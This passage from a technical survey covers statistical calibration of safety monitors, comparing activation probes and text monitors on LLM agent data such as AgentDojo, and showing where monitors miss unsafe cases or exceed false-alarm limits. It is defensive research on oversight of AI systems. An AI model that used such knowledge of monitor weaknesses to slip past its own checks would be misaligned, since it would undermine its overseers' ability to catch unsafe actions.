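The procedure requires independent units from the same distribution as those in deployment. By the earlier failure-rate calculation, even the highest score is a valid threshold only with at least 59 units for a 5% limit, or 29 for a 10% limit. ST-WebAgentBench had only 23, so its monitors could never raise an alarm, even though the activation probe had an AUROC of 0.874. Their false-alarm rate of zero is therefore not evidence that they work well.

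*Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues, 2026) compared average and high-confidence calibration on mathematical solutions and harmful conversations. Both kept false alarms within their limits, and the average version detected more errors in the mathematical solutions. The monitors in both cases raise an alarm at the first step whose safety score falls below the threshold. They flagged wrong solutions about halfway through on average, earlier than more complex monitors based on sequential tests.

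### Activations against visible text

A model computes its activations from the text it has read, so they cannot contain information about the outcome that the text lacks. A sufficiently capable reader of the same text could therefore predict the outcome as well as a probe on the activations. A probe that beats a particular text monitor has used the information better than that monitor did, but it has not found a hidden intention.

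Gao's text monitor uses word patterns. For LASR and AgentDojo, it also uses three forecasts from a separate 14-billion-parameter Qwen model. Each cell in the last two columns gives the false-alarm rate, then the detection rate.

| Data and monitor | AUROC | 5% limit (%) | 10% limit (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models Under Pressure, text | 0.940 | 0.3 / 37.8 | 5.0 / 66.6 |
| Models Under Pressure, activations | 0.945 | 1.0 / 50.0 | 2.0 / 64.6 |
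| Models Under Pressure, both | 0.957 | 0.7 / 64.2 | 2.3 / 74.2 |
| LASR, text | 0.899 | 4.7 / 61.3 | 11.8 / 74.1 |
| LASR, activations | 0.934 | 1.8 / 71.9 | 8.7 / 77.8 |
| LASR, both | 0.935 | 2.4 / 71.9 | 9.1 / 78.2 |
| AgentDojo, text | 0.786 | 2.7 / 5.3 | 20.0 / 57.9 |
| AgentDojo, activations | 0.803 | 0.0 / 5.3 | 18.7 / 52.6 |
| AgentDojo, both | 0.799 | 0.0 / 2.6 | 20.0 / 57.9 |

Activations helped on the first two data sets but not on AgentDojo. On LASR, adding them to the text monitor raised detection by 10.6 percentage points at the 5% limit and 4.1 at the 10% limit, with both 95% intervals above zero. A second AgentDojo probe, which averages the activations over the whole request, had an AUROC of 0.922 for single attempts but detected none of the 38 unsafe cases at the 5% limit.

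No monitor reached the 80% detection rate that Gao required at both limits. On Models Under Pressure, part of the shortfall comes from the small calibration set. With only 69 calibration inputs, the 5% threshold has to be the highest score, so the combined monitor raised false alarms on only 0.7% of inputs. At its 10% threshold, the same monitor had a detection rate of 74.2% and a false-alarm rate of 2.3%, still well below 5%. More calibration inputs would therefore probably raise detection at the 5% limit to at least 74%.

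A high AUROC can also be the wrong training target for a probe. In an exploratory LASR test, Gao trained a probe only on its ranking at false-alarm rates up to 10%. The AUROC fell from 0.934 to 0.918, but detection at the 10% limit rose from 77.8% to 81.1%, with fewer false alarms. A similar attempt for the 5% limit reduced detection from 71.9% to 57.4%.

The model's uncertainty about its next words is a simpler signal, and measuring it requires no access to activations. In *Confidence Without Cause* (2026), a probe's AUROC was 0.033 higher than that of a fitted measure of this uncertainty, with a 95% interval from −0.074 to 0.141. But such signals are not always good enough. When Schirmer and colleagues replaced a separate step-checking model with the solver's own word probabilities, and limited false alarms to about 30%, the detection rate fell from over 90% to around 50%.

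### Frozen thresholds on new tasks

Gao set the AgentDojo thresholds on one group of user tasks and applied them unchanged to the same agent on other tasks. At the 10% limit, the activation monitor raised false alarms in 14 of 75 cases with safe attempts, when about 4 would be expected. If the calibration and test cases were independent and came from the same distribution, 14 or more false alarms would occur about 0.2% of the time.

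Gao concludes that the two groups of cases differ. The text monitor overshot its limit just as badly, so the cause is probably the tasks rather than anything specific to activations. Another possible explanation is that the calibration cases are not independent. Gao keeps cases with the same user task in the same group, so some of the 100 calibration cases may be variants of one task. They would then provide less evidence than 100 independent cases, and confidence in the threshold would be lower than the stated 95%.

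The false-alarm rate also differed between tools. At the 5% limit, both of the text monitor's false alarms came from tasks in Slack, a messaging program, where the rate was 14.3%, compared with 2.7% overall. With so few cases, the AgentDojo results are weak evidence of how often activation monitors fail in general. The test also had 38 unsafe cases, two fewer than the minimum Gao had set in advance.

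The LASR thresholds did better on new requests. On the 762 test requests that were not in the training data, the combined monitor detected 70.7% of refusals with 2.1% false alarms at the 5% limit. None of these experiments tests a threshold on a different agent, and a new agent could change the scores more than a new task does.

### Why successive turns are not exchangeable

Suppose an agent booking a flight for a user picks the wrong date, and the user corrects it. The correction only makes sense after the mistake, so the turns can't be reordered. One error also makes others more likely, because the model reads its earlier answers as part of each new prompt. Twenty turns from one conversation therefore provide less evidence than one turn from each of twenty conversations.

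*Sequential Statistical Inference for Large Language Models* (Xie, 2026), a discussion article for statisticians, describes a conversation as a process in which each prompt may depend on everything before it. Users adapt to the responses, and tools feed their results back to the model. Exchangeability is therefore "difficult to justify" even if the software stays the same.

As with robot runs, a designer can calibrate on whole conversations instead. This does not account for changes between conversations, which can happen when developers update the model, its document sources change, or users learn new ways to phrase requests. Xie recommends tracking a reliability score over time and suspending the old guarantee when the score shows a lasting change.

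### Certifying the start of a reasoning trace

Many models write out reasoning steps before they answer. When the answer is wrong, the first steps are often still right. *Conformal Certification of Reasoning Trace Prefixes* (Cheung, Veeraraghavan and colleagues, 2026) presents CROP, a method that keeps the opening steps and limits the chance that they contain an error.

CROP uses a risk score for each reasoning step, which can come from a process reward model (a network trained to score individual steps). It keeps all steps before the first one whose score exceeds a threshold $\lambda$. If the scores are 0.02, 0.05, 0.31 and 0.04 and $\lambda$ is 0.16, CROP keeps the first two steps. It discards the fourth step despite its low score because it may build on the third.

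To set the threshold, CROP counts the calibration traces whose kept part contains a labelled error. Raising $\lambda$ can only lengthen the kept part, so this count never falls. With $n$ calibration traces and a limit of $\alpha$, CROP chooses the largest $\lambda$ for which

$$\frac{1 + \text{number of kept parts with an error}}{n+1} \le \alpha.$$

With 99 traces and a 5% limit, at most 4 of the kept parts may contain a labelled error. If whole traces are exchangeable, the kept part of the next trace then has at most a 5% chance of containing one.

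CROP's stopping rule is nearly the same as the one Schirmer and colleagues use for alarms, but they calibrate on correct outputs to limit false alarms, while CROP limits missed errors. CROP works on completed traces, though it could run live if each score used only the steps written so far.

Cheung and colleagues compared CROP with a calibrated method that keeps either the whole trace or nothing, at a 5% limit. On arithmetic problems, CROP kept 97.2% of steps and the other method 95.8%. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, CROP kept 81.6% and the other method 77.9%. As with alarms, the kept part was sometimes shorter when the step scores had a higher AUROC.

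Four models were also asked to finish the solution from the steps that CROP kept. In five of eight combinations of model and data set, these steps led to more correct answers than the question alone, the full trace, or the result of the all-or-nothing method. The largest gain was 5.5 percentage points. Llama did about 1.2 points worse with CROP on both data sets, perhaps because a related model had written the original traces and Llama tended to repeat that model's wrong answers.

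The guarantee averages over all traces, including those without errors. The arithmetic and GSM8K sets have 2,819 traces and 1,006 labelled errors, so at most 36% of the traces contain errors. If CROP kept an error in the full 5% of traces that the guarantee allows, it would keep one in at least 14% of the traces that contain errors. On a set of logic problems where only 1.8% of traces contained errors, it kept every step of every trace and still met the limit. The guarantee also does not cover errors that the annotators missed.

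### Bayesian fine-tuning and stated confidence

A Bayesian monitor could give a probability of failure for the current action. Computing a posterior over all the weights of a large language model is impractical, so researchers restrict it to a small set of weights. *Bayesian-LoRA* (Lin, Guan and colleagues, 2026) builds on LoRA, a fine-tuning method that keeps the original weights fixed and adds to them the product of two small learned matrices. Bayesian-LoRA learns a distribution over these matrices, draws several versions and averages the resulting predictions.

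The table shows expected calibration error in percentage points for Llama-2-7B after fine-tuning on a set of science questions. The small-shift column gives the average error on two other sets of science questions, and the large-shift column gives the average error on computing, engineering, law and health questions.

| Method | Familiar | Small shift | Large shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary LoRA | 9.8 | 19.0 | 35.5 |
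| Monte Carlo dropout | 8.8 | 18.5 | 35.0 |
| Ensemble of saved training stages | 4.7 | 14.9 | 30.7 |
| Temperature scaling | 7.2 | 7.9 | 18.2 |
| Laplace approximation | 3.5 | 4.3 | 17.2 |
| Bayesian-LoRA | 5.7 | 6.7 | 15.2 |

The Laplace approximation fits a normal distribution around the weights after ordinary training. Temperature scaling, a non-Bayesian method, only divides the model's raw scores by a single number fitted on held-out data, yet it accounted for most of the improvement under large shifts. Dropout barely helped. The ensemble did well on familiar questions but poorly under shift, perhaps because its members were stages of one training run, which resemble each other more than separately trained networks do.

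Even the best method was off by 15 points under large shifts, where its accuracy averaged 43%. Averaging four versions takes 2.8 times as long as one ordinary prediction. These tests cover question answering, so they do not show how many failures an alarm based on these probabilities would detect.

There is less evidence on Bayesian or ensemble probes. In *Can Linear Probes Measure LLM Uncertainty?*, Dakhmouche, Letellier and Gorji (2025) fitted Bayesian linear models that predict each layer's output from the previous layer's, and reported that these gave better uncertainty scores than existing methods did. In *From Signals to Transfer* (2026), an ensemble of probes averaged an AUROC of 62.0% on unfamiliar topics, while one of the single probes averaged 60.4%, a difference that chance could explain. The comparison does not test calibration.

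Safety monitors that are not Bayesian also lose calibration on new data. *CorrectGuard* (2026) tested models that estimate whether a safety filter's decision is correct. On data sets left out of training, the best model had an average calibration error of 20.6 points.

An error of this size matters if the operator sets the alarm threshold by comparing the costs of reviews and failures. Suppose a review costs $1 and always prevents a failure, while an undetected failure costs $10. The operator should then review any action with a failure probability above 10%. If the monitor estimates 5% when the true probability is 20%, the action would go through without review. A conformal limit on false alarms doesn't require a calibrated score, but the calibration tasks must resemble the new ones.

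No published experiment seems to compare a Bayesian monitor with a conformal one on the same alarm task for language models. Such an experiment could use Gao's procedure to set alarm thresholds on the Bayesian monitor's failure probability and on an ordinary probe's score, then compare the two monitors' detection rates at the same false-alarm limit. It could also check whether the Bayesian probabilities match observed failure rates on familiar and new tasks.

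## How calibration is tested and what breaks it

A builder can test a monitor's intervals by counting how often they contain the true value on fresh runs. This count has a sampling error, and so does the calibration that set the intervals' width, so the builder needs to know the size of both errors to tell whether a low count indicates a fault.

### Reading a single coverage figure

Suppose a conformal monitor with a 90% target covers the true margin in 87% of 1,000 independent test runs. Whether this is suspicious depends on the size of the calibration set.

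With 99 calibration errors, the 90th smallest becomes the interval's half-width $q$. The monitor's true coverage is the share of all future errors that are no larger than $q$. To see how it varies, replace each calibration error with the share of future errors that are smaller. If the errors are independent and have no ties, these shares are uniformly distributed between 0 and 1. The true coverage therefore behaves like the 90th smallest of 99 uniform random numbers, which has a Beta(90, 10) distribution. In general, if $q$ is the $k$-th smallest of $N$ errors,

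$$\text{true coverage} \sim \text{Beta}(k,\; N+1-k).$$

When a conformal monitor is set to 90% coverage, its actual coverage varies with the calibration data. The standard deviation is 3.0 percentage points if the monitor is calibrated on 99 prediction errors and 0.95 points if it is calibrated on 999. Measuring coverage on 1,000 test runs adds a sampling error of about 0.95 points.

| Calibration examples | Standard deviation of true coverage (points) | Including test sampling error (points) | How far 87% is below 90% |
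|---|---|---|---|
| 99 | 3.0 | 3.1 | 1.0 standard deviations |
| 999 | 0.95 | 1.3 | 2.2 standard deviations |

A result of 87% is unremarkable with 99 calibration examples, but with 999, a result this low would occur by chance only 1–2% of the time, so the builder should look for a cause.

Based on the same 1,000 runs, this monitor's coverage is probably between 85% and 89%. An operator who needs 90% coverage should recalibrate it on more runs, even if the method worked exactly as the theory predicts.

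### Several levels and the interval width

A monitor can be well calibrated at one coverage level and poorly calibrated at others. *Beyond Car Sharing* (Lobato, Achir and Viana, 2026) forecasts how much computing power nearby cars could lend a base station one second later. A controller accepts computing tasks only up to a chosen quantile of the forecast, much as a cautious monitor classifies a run as safe only if the lower end of its interval is positive. The data came from Beijing taxis, with one day held out for testing. Each of the 45 base stations had its own networks.

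The table shows coverage at the 95% level, the average gap between stated and observed coverage at four levels (50%, 80%, 90% and 95%), and the width of the 95% interval in trillions of operations per second. One car supplies 275 trillion operations per second.

| Method | Coverage at the 95% level (%) | Average gap over four levels (points) | Width of 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bayesian network (variational) | 95.7 | 13.2 | 287 |
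| Monte Carlo dropout | 99.0 | 19.8 | 1,006 |
| Deep ensemble | 98.1 | 18.0 | 313 |

The Bayesian network looks nearly perfect at the 95% level, where its typical gap is only 0.8 points. Its average gap across all four levels is 13.2 points, so the gaps at the other three must average roughly 17 points. Lobato and colleagues say they rescaled the uncertainty to fit the 95% level on the previous day's data, so the 95.7% result mainly shows that this adjustment still worked a day later.

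The average gap also doesn't show whether the network was overconfident or underconfident. It was 11.8 points at stations where the number of cars was stable and 12.4 points where it was volatile. But the network was overconfident at the stable stations, with coverage up to 17 points too low, and underconfident at the volatile ones, with coverage up to 24 points too high, so a single scaling factor cannot correct both.

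Dropout had higher coverage than the Bayesian network, but its intervals were 3.5 times as wide. The ensemble's intervals were only slightly wider than the Bayesian network's, and its central forecasts were more accurate, with a median error of 20 compared with 36. A builder who cared most about the central forecast might reasonably prefer the ensemble.

Coverage also depends on the number of weight samples. At the volatile stations, the coverage of the Bayesian network's 95% intervals varied by 14.3 percentage points between stations and repetitions with 25 samples, and by 1.9 points with 1,000. A builder should therefore test coverage with the number of samples the monitor will use in operation.

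### Checking stated probabilities

A reliability diagram is the usual way to show the calibration of a monitor that gives probabilities of failure. It groups predictions by stated probability and plots each group's observed failure rate against its average prediction. If the monitor is perfectly calibrated, every point lies on the diagonal. The diagram shows which ranges of probability are too high or too low, while expected calibration error gives only the average size of the gap between predicted and observed rates.

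Haußmann and colleagues warn that expected calibration error depends on the choice of bins and can hide calibration failures. Suppose a bin holds equal numbers of cases with predicted failure probabilities of 5% and 15%, but the first group fails 15% of the time and the second 5%. The average prediction and the failure rate are both 10%, so the bin contributes no error even though the monitor ranks the two groups in the wrong order.

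Small samples, by contrast, inflate the measured error. If 200 predictions are spread evenly over ten bins, a perfectly calibrated monitor will have an expected calibration error of about 7 percentage points by chance. Comparing two monitors by this measure requires far more than 200 predictions, or at least a calculation of how large the error would be if both were perfectly calibrated.

When failures are rare, a seriously miscalibrated monitor can still have a small calibration error. A monitor that always predicts a 1% chance of failure when 3% of runs fail has an error of 2 percentage points, but it understates the failure rate by a factor of three. Builders should therefore also compare predicted and observed failures as a ratio, using bins wide enough to contain a reasonable number of failures.

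A calibrated monitor may still be unable to tell runs apart, like the earlier one that outputs 2% before every run. Haußmann and colleagues therefore recommend adding a proper scoring rule, which gives the best expected score when the stated probabilities are the true ones. One example is the Brier score, the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome, with failure counted as 1 and success as 0. Lower scores are better. If 2% of runs fail, the earlier monitor scores 0.0196. Suppose another monitor predicts 20% for a tenth of runs and 0% for the rest, and all failures occur in that tenth. It is also perfectly calibrated, but it scores 0.016.

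### Coverage within groups

A builder can find where a monitor's intervals fail by testing them separately in different conditions. In *Identifying Trust Regions of Bayesian Neural Networks*, Walker, Reith-Braun and colleagues divide the input range into regions and run two tests in each. A binomial test checks whether the number of true values inside the 95% intervals is compatible with 95% coverage. The other test divides each squared error by the network's predicted variance and averages the results. An average well above 1 means the network is overconfident or biased, and one well below 1 means its intervals are too wide.

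They tried this on two artificial problems with a single input. Both tests rejected the regions beyond the ends of the training data. In one problem, they had also removed the middle 30% of the training data. Two approximate Bayesian methods stayed calibrated across this gap, while two others were overconfident or biased in part of it. A lack of training data therefore does not always mean poor calibration, and test data from the gap were needed to tell which methods to trust there.

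A region that passes may still have poor coverage. Walker and colleagues used at least 200 test points for most regions in that problem, with a 1% chance of wrongly rejecting a calibrated region. By the binomial formula, a region with 200 points passes if 181 to 197 of them (90.5% to 98.5%) fall inside the 95% intervals. Testing many groups also makes false rejections more likely. With ten independent groups tested at the 1% level, the chance of wrongly rejecting at least one is about 10%.

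For a driving monitor, natural groups would be weather, speed and road type. The builder has to choose them before seeing the results, because anyone who searches through enough groupings will almost always find one that looks badly calibrated.

### Credible and conformal sets on changed images

*On the Out-of-Distribution Coverage* (Scemama and Kapusta, 2023) tests whether adding conformal prediction to Bayesian neural networks helps when images change. The networks' credible sets add labels from most to least probable until the total probability exceeds 95%. For the conformal sets, the threshold is set using 1,000 held-out images to give 95% coverage. The table shows results for familiar photographs in ten classes.

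| Method | Coverage of credible sets (%) | Labels per credible set | Labels per conformal set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 88 | 1.38 | 2.12 |
| Deep ensemble | 95 | 1.76 | 1.72 |
| Variational inference | 99 | 2.97 | 1.85 |
| Hamiltonian Monte Carlo (stochastic version) | 99 | 2.82 | 1.80 |
| Laplace approximation | 99 | 4.96 | 2.06 |

Conformal prediction enlarged the prediction sets of the ordinary network, which was overconfident, and shrank those of the last three methods, which were underconfident. Shrinking the sets brought coverage on familiar images closer to 95% but removed a safety margin that helped on changed ones. On corrupted photographs, the smaller sets reduced coverage by up to about 20 percentage points for Hamiltonian Monte Carlo and 10 for variational inference. On medical scans taken from a different angle, Hamiltonian Monte Carlo lost about 21 points, while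 the ordinary network gained about 10 with one type of conformal set.

The Bayesian sets covered unfamiliar images better than the conformal sets largely because they were larger. Scemama and Kapusta conclude that anyone who prioritises coverage on such images is generally better off using these Bayesian methods without conformal prediction. But a builder can get similarly large sets by choosing a stricter conformal level, and will then know what coverage to expect on familiar data. With a 1% error level, conformal sets for Hamiltonian Monte Carlo contained 3.02 labels on average, slightly more than its 95% credible sets.

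For a monitor with only two labels, "safe" and "unsafe", larger prediction sets mean more undecided cases. An underconfident Bayesian monitor may miss fewer dangers in unexpected rain, but it will interrupt more runs in good weather.

### Five regression methods under real shifts

The tests in *How Reliable is Your Regression Model's Uncertainty Under Real-World Distribution Shifts?* (Gustafsson, Danelljan and Schön, 2023) are closer to the case of monitors that predict margins. The paper compares five methods for estimating uncertainty when a network predicts a number from an image: a fixed-width conformal interval, an ensemble, a network that predicts a mean and variance, an ensemble of such networks, and quantile regression. All five received a conformal correction on held-out images, with a target of 90% coverage.

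| Task | Training data, then test data | Coverage (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Counting cells | Same range of counts | About 90 for all methods |
| Counting cells | 50–150 cells, then 1–200 | About 59 for the ensemble of mean-and-variance networks |
| Wealth from satellite images | Different African countries | 82–89 |
| Heart volume | Contracted hearts, then relaxed ones | 60–80 |
| Size of skin lesions | Austria, then Australia | At most about 82 |
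| Area of cell nuclei in tissue | Different hospitals | Mostly 55–70 |
| Area of buildings from the air | Dense US cities, then rural Europe | At most about 81 |

No method reached 90% coverage on any of the six real-world data sets. Ensembles did best overall but were also overconfident. Coverage fell each time the team narrowed the range of cell counts in the training images while leaving the test range unchanged.

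Another method withheld predictions for images whose internal features were unlike those of the training images. It did better than the other methods, but the remaining predictions were still overconfident in many cases. Coverage therefore still needs to be tested on the predictions that a rejection rule accepts.

Gustafsson and colleagues deliberately chose difficult shifts, so a monitor's coverage may not fall this far in ordinary use. But a network that estimates an aircraft's position from camera images does the same kind of task as those they tested. For a monitor of such a network, the results are strong evidence that calibrating a conformal interval on clear mornings gives little protection in rain, and that using an ensemble instead does not solve the problem.

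### Dependent steps, feedback and reused data

Dependence between examples can also threaten calibration, because it makes calibration and test sets less informative than the same number of independent examples. Suppose hits and misses at neighbouring time steps have a correlation of 0.9, which fades geometrically with distance. A thousand steps then provide about as much information as 53 independent ones, and the standard error of a 90% coverage estimate is 4.1 percentage points instead of 0.95.

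The taxi data have this problem. The taxis reported their positions only every few minutes, and Lobato and colleagues kept each one at its last known station until the next report. Many of the one-second forecasts were probably predictions of no change, so a day of them provides much less evidence than the number of seconds suggests.

Dependence may also explain why Gustafsson and colleagues found coverage of only 82% to 89% on brain-scan data with no deliberate shift. The 6,116 image slices in the calibration set came from only about a hundred scans. If slices from the same scan have similar errors, coverage will vary between calibration sets almost as much as it would with a hundred independent examples, so a shortfall of a few points would not be surprising.

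A builder can avoid this problem by calibrating and testing on whole runs, as described for robots and conversations. If only one long recording exists, the builder can divide it into blocks longer than the dependence lasts and treat each block as one example. This makes the sample much smaller.

A monitor's own warnings can also spoil its calibration data. Suppose it raises alarms on 100 runs, 60 of which would have failed without intervention. The fallback controller prevents 55 of those failures, so the logs show only 5. A builder who treats the other 95 alarms as false will raise the threshold and make a good monitor worse. The warnings also change which states the system visits, as with the insulin controller, so even correctly labelled older runs may no longer be representative.

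One solution is to run the monitor silently and record its alarms without acting on them. This is acceptable in a simulator or when failures do little harm. On a real aircraft, the builder can replay each alarm in simulation to estimate what would have happened if the alarm had been ignored, but the estimate depends on the simulator. Afterwards, the builder still has to test the complete system with the fallback switched on, because only that test covers the states the system will visit.

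Reusing calibration data is easier to prevent. Suppose a builder calibrates 20 equally good predictors on the same 99 runs and keeps the one with the narrowest 90% interval. If their errors were independent, the chosen predictor's true coverage would average about 84%, because the narrowest interval usually belongs to a predictor whose calibration errors happened to be small. Real predictors tend to make similar errors, so coverage will usually drop less. Calibrating the chosen predictor again on fresh runs removes the drop.

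### Reweighting, widening and adapting

The intervals in the earlier example succeed in 96% of dry runs and 36% of wet ones. Average coverage is 90% when it rains in a tenth of runs, but drops to 66% when it rains in half of them, even though the network and its intervals are the same. If the builder knows how the data have shifted, they can sometimes correct the intervals.

Reweighting gives each calibration error a weight equal to the frequency of its conditions in deployment divided by their frequency in calibration. Wet runs get a weight of 5 and dry runs about 0.56. The half-width $q$ is then the value below which 90% of the total weight lies, counting the new run's weight as if its error were infinite. This restores average coverage if the weights are correct and errors within each kind of weather follow the same distribution as in calibration.

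Reweighting also makes the sample less informative. With these weights, 1,000 calibration runs give about as much information as 360 unweighted ones. Reweighting can't correct for snow, because it never occurred in calibration. The builder usually has to estimate the weights from unlabelled data, and errors in them weaken the guarantee.

If the builder knows only that the shift is small, they can compensate by widening the intervals. When the total variation distance between the old and new error distributions is at most $d$, coverage can fall by at most $d$, so keeping 90% coverage with $d$ = 5% means calibrating at 95%. The builder doesn't need to know which conditions changed, but someone has to justify the value of $d$. In the rain example, the distance is up to 40%, so the builder would have to calibrate at 130%, which is impossible. Widening therefore cannot guarantee 90% coverage there,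 although reweighting can.

Adaptive thresholds need neither weights nor a bound on the shift. After each forecast, the monitor checks whether the interval contained the true value and adjusts the error level $\alpha_t$ for the next one:

$$\alpha_{t+1} = \alpha_t + \gamma\,(\alpha - \text{miss}_t).$$

Here $\alpha$ is the target error level, $\gamma$ is the step size, and $\text{miss}_t$ is 1 after a miss and 0 after a hit. With $\alpha$ at 10% and $\gamma$ at 0.01, a miss lowers the next error level by 0.9 percentage points, which widens the interval, and a hit raises it by 0.1 percentage points. The interval becomes infinite if the error level falls to zero or below, and empty if it reaches one.

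The method works without exchangeability because the error level can never move far outside the range from 0 to 1. This limits the sum of the adjustments, so the miss rate over many forecasts must be close to the target. If the level starts at 10%, the miss rate over $T$ forecasts is within $0.91/(0.01\,T)$ of 10%, which is 9.1 percentage points after 1,000 forecasts and 0.9 after 10,000.

This guarantee covers only the long-run average. The intervals can miss repeatedly at the start of a storm and offset those misses later by being too wide. The monitor also needs the true outcome soon after each forecast. This is realistic for a forecast of blood glucose in 30 minutes, but less so for a collision that the fallback controller prevented. An adjustment that begins after a miss may come too late for rare and severe failures.

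### Checking continuously without false alarms

Once a monitor is in use, its operator will want to check its coverage repeatedly. An ordinary test with a 5% false-alarm rate has that rate only for a single check. The chance of at least one false alarm grows with each further check, just as it does with each step of a robot's run.

*Anytime-Valid Monitoring of Robust Stochastic Models* (Kurečka, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2026) describes a monitor that can test a system against a probabilistic model of it after every step. The monitor does this by placing imaginary bets. It starts with a wealth of 1 and stakes everything at each step, on terms that would not increase its wealth on average if the model were right. It raises an alarm if its wealth reaches 20. If the model is right, the chance of this ever happening is at most 5%, however long the run lasts.

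In one example, an agent moves along a line, and the model gives each intended move a 65% to 85% chance of success. One bet multiplies the wealth by 1.1 after a success and by 0.4 after a failure. It is acceptable because even at 85%, the average factor is 0.85 × 1.1 + 0.15 × 0.4 = 0.995, which is below 1. If wind raises the success rate to 95% for moves to the right, and the agent always moves right, the wealth reaches 20 after about 67 steps.

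The same method can test coverage. For a 90% interval, a bet can multiply the wealth by 2 after a miss and by 8/9 after a hit. This bet is fair if 10% of intervals miss, because the multiplier then averages 1. If a storm raises the miss rate to 30%, the wealth reaches 20 after about 24 forecasts. A monitor calibrated on few runs may miss 13% of the time even when nothing is wrong, so the bets should be fair at the highest miss rate the operator would tolerate. The outcome of each bet must also be known before the next one begins. If a monitor forecasts 2 seconds ahead every tenth of a second, the test should use only one forecast in 20.

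The guarantee limits false alarms but does not ensure quick detection. On a line of 13 cells, with an agent that chose to move left 90% of the time, detection took about 130 steps with a test given the wind in advance. It took about 2,100 steps with a test that learned every transition separately, about 1,200 with one that used only the model's predicted probabilities, and about 350 with one that also used the agent's position.

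The test based on predicted probabilities failed completely when the agent moved left and right equally often. The model gave every move a 25% chance of failure, but the true chance was 5% for moves to the right and 45% for moves to the left. The average was still 25%, so the test detected no error. A continuous check of average coverage has the same weakness. The operator can reduce it by running separate tests for important groups and dividing the 5% false-alarm rate among them.

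### Valid intervals that are of little use

A monitor can have correct coverage and still be poor at judging risk. *Learning Robust Markov Models for Safe Runtime Monitoring* (Skurka, Junges and colleagues, 2026) compares several monitors on simulated tasks, including an aircraft landing while vehicles cross the runway. The paper's own monitor learns a hidden Markov model, in which the system moves at random between states that the monitor infers from noisy observations. It learns a range for each transition probability and reports the highest risk that these ranges allow.

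Skurka and colleagues compared each monitor with an ideal one that knows the true model. The Markov monitor missed fewer dangerous cases than the ideal monitor on nearly every task, and its false-alarm rate was only slightly higher. A conformal monitor trained on the same amount of data was much less accurate. They attribute its lower accuracy to the assumption, built into its design, that the current state determines the future.

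Suppose a collision follows from one state in 20% of runs and from another in 40%, and an operator intervenes when the risk is above 30%. A conformal monitor with a 10% error level may return the set "safe or unsafe" for both states. That set always contains the correct label, but it doesn't help the operator decide whether to intervene. With a calibrated probability for each state, the operator could intervene only in the second.

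The Markov monitor had an advantage in this comparison because Skurka and colleagues gave it the system's possible states and transitions, and the simulated systems were themselves Markov models. When they withheld some of the state variables, its estimates became less accurate, and on one task it underestimated some risks. On the largest tasks, every method's estimates were far from the ideal monitor's. The Markov monitor was also slower, taking 20 milliseconds per estimate on one task compared with 1.6 for the conformal monitor. The study does not report the conformal monitor's coverage, so that monitor's poor accuracy is not evidence that its guarantee failed.

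### A test protocol

A builder could test a monitor in these steps:

1. Before collecting results, write down what counts as a failure, what counts as one example (usually a whole run), the target coverage or false-alarm rate, and the groups to test separately.
2. Divide the runs into four sets, for training, design choices, calibration and final testing. Keep related runs, such as those from the same patient or route, in the same set.
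3. Finish all design choices, then calibrate once. Use the Beta distribution to work out how much coverage could vary with this many calibration runs, and collect more if the range is too wide.
4. On the final test runs, measure coverage at several levels, such as 50%, 80%, 90% and 95%, together with the interval width. Count separately the cases in which the true margin was below the interval, since these are the dangerous misses.
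5. If the monitor gives probabilities, draw a reliability diagram with the number of cases in each bin. Compare the monitor's Brier score with that of a constant prediction equal to the overall failure rate.
6. Repeat the coverage test in each group and report a confidence interval for each result. Mark groups with too few runs as untested, not as passed.
7. Measure how often "safe" verdicts are wrong, how many runs receive one, and the detection and false-alarm rates. Recalculate the share of alarms that are real for the failure rate expected in operation.
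8. Test on conditions left out of calibration, such as snow or a new sensor, and report these results separately. Then test the complete system with the monitor's warnings and the fallback switched on.
9. In operation, record every forecast and its outcome, and run a continuously valid test of coverage. Decide in advance what an alarm from this test will trigger, such as a switch to the fallback until the monitor has passed steps 3 to 8 again on new data.
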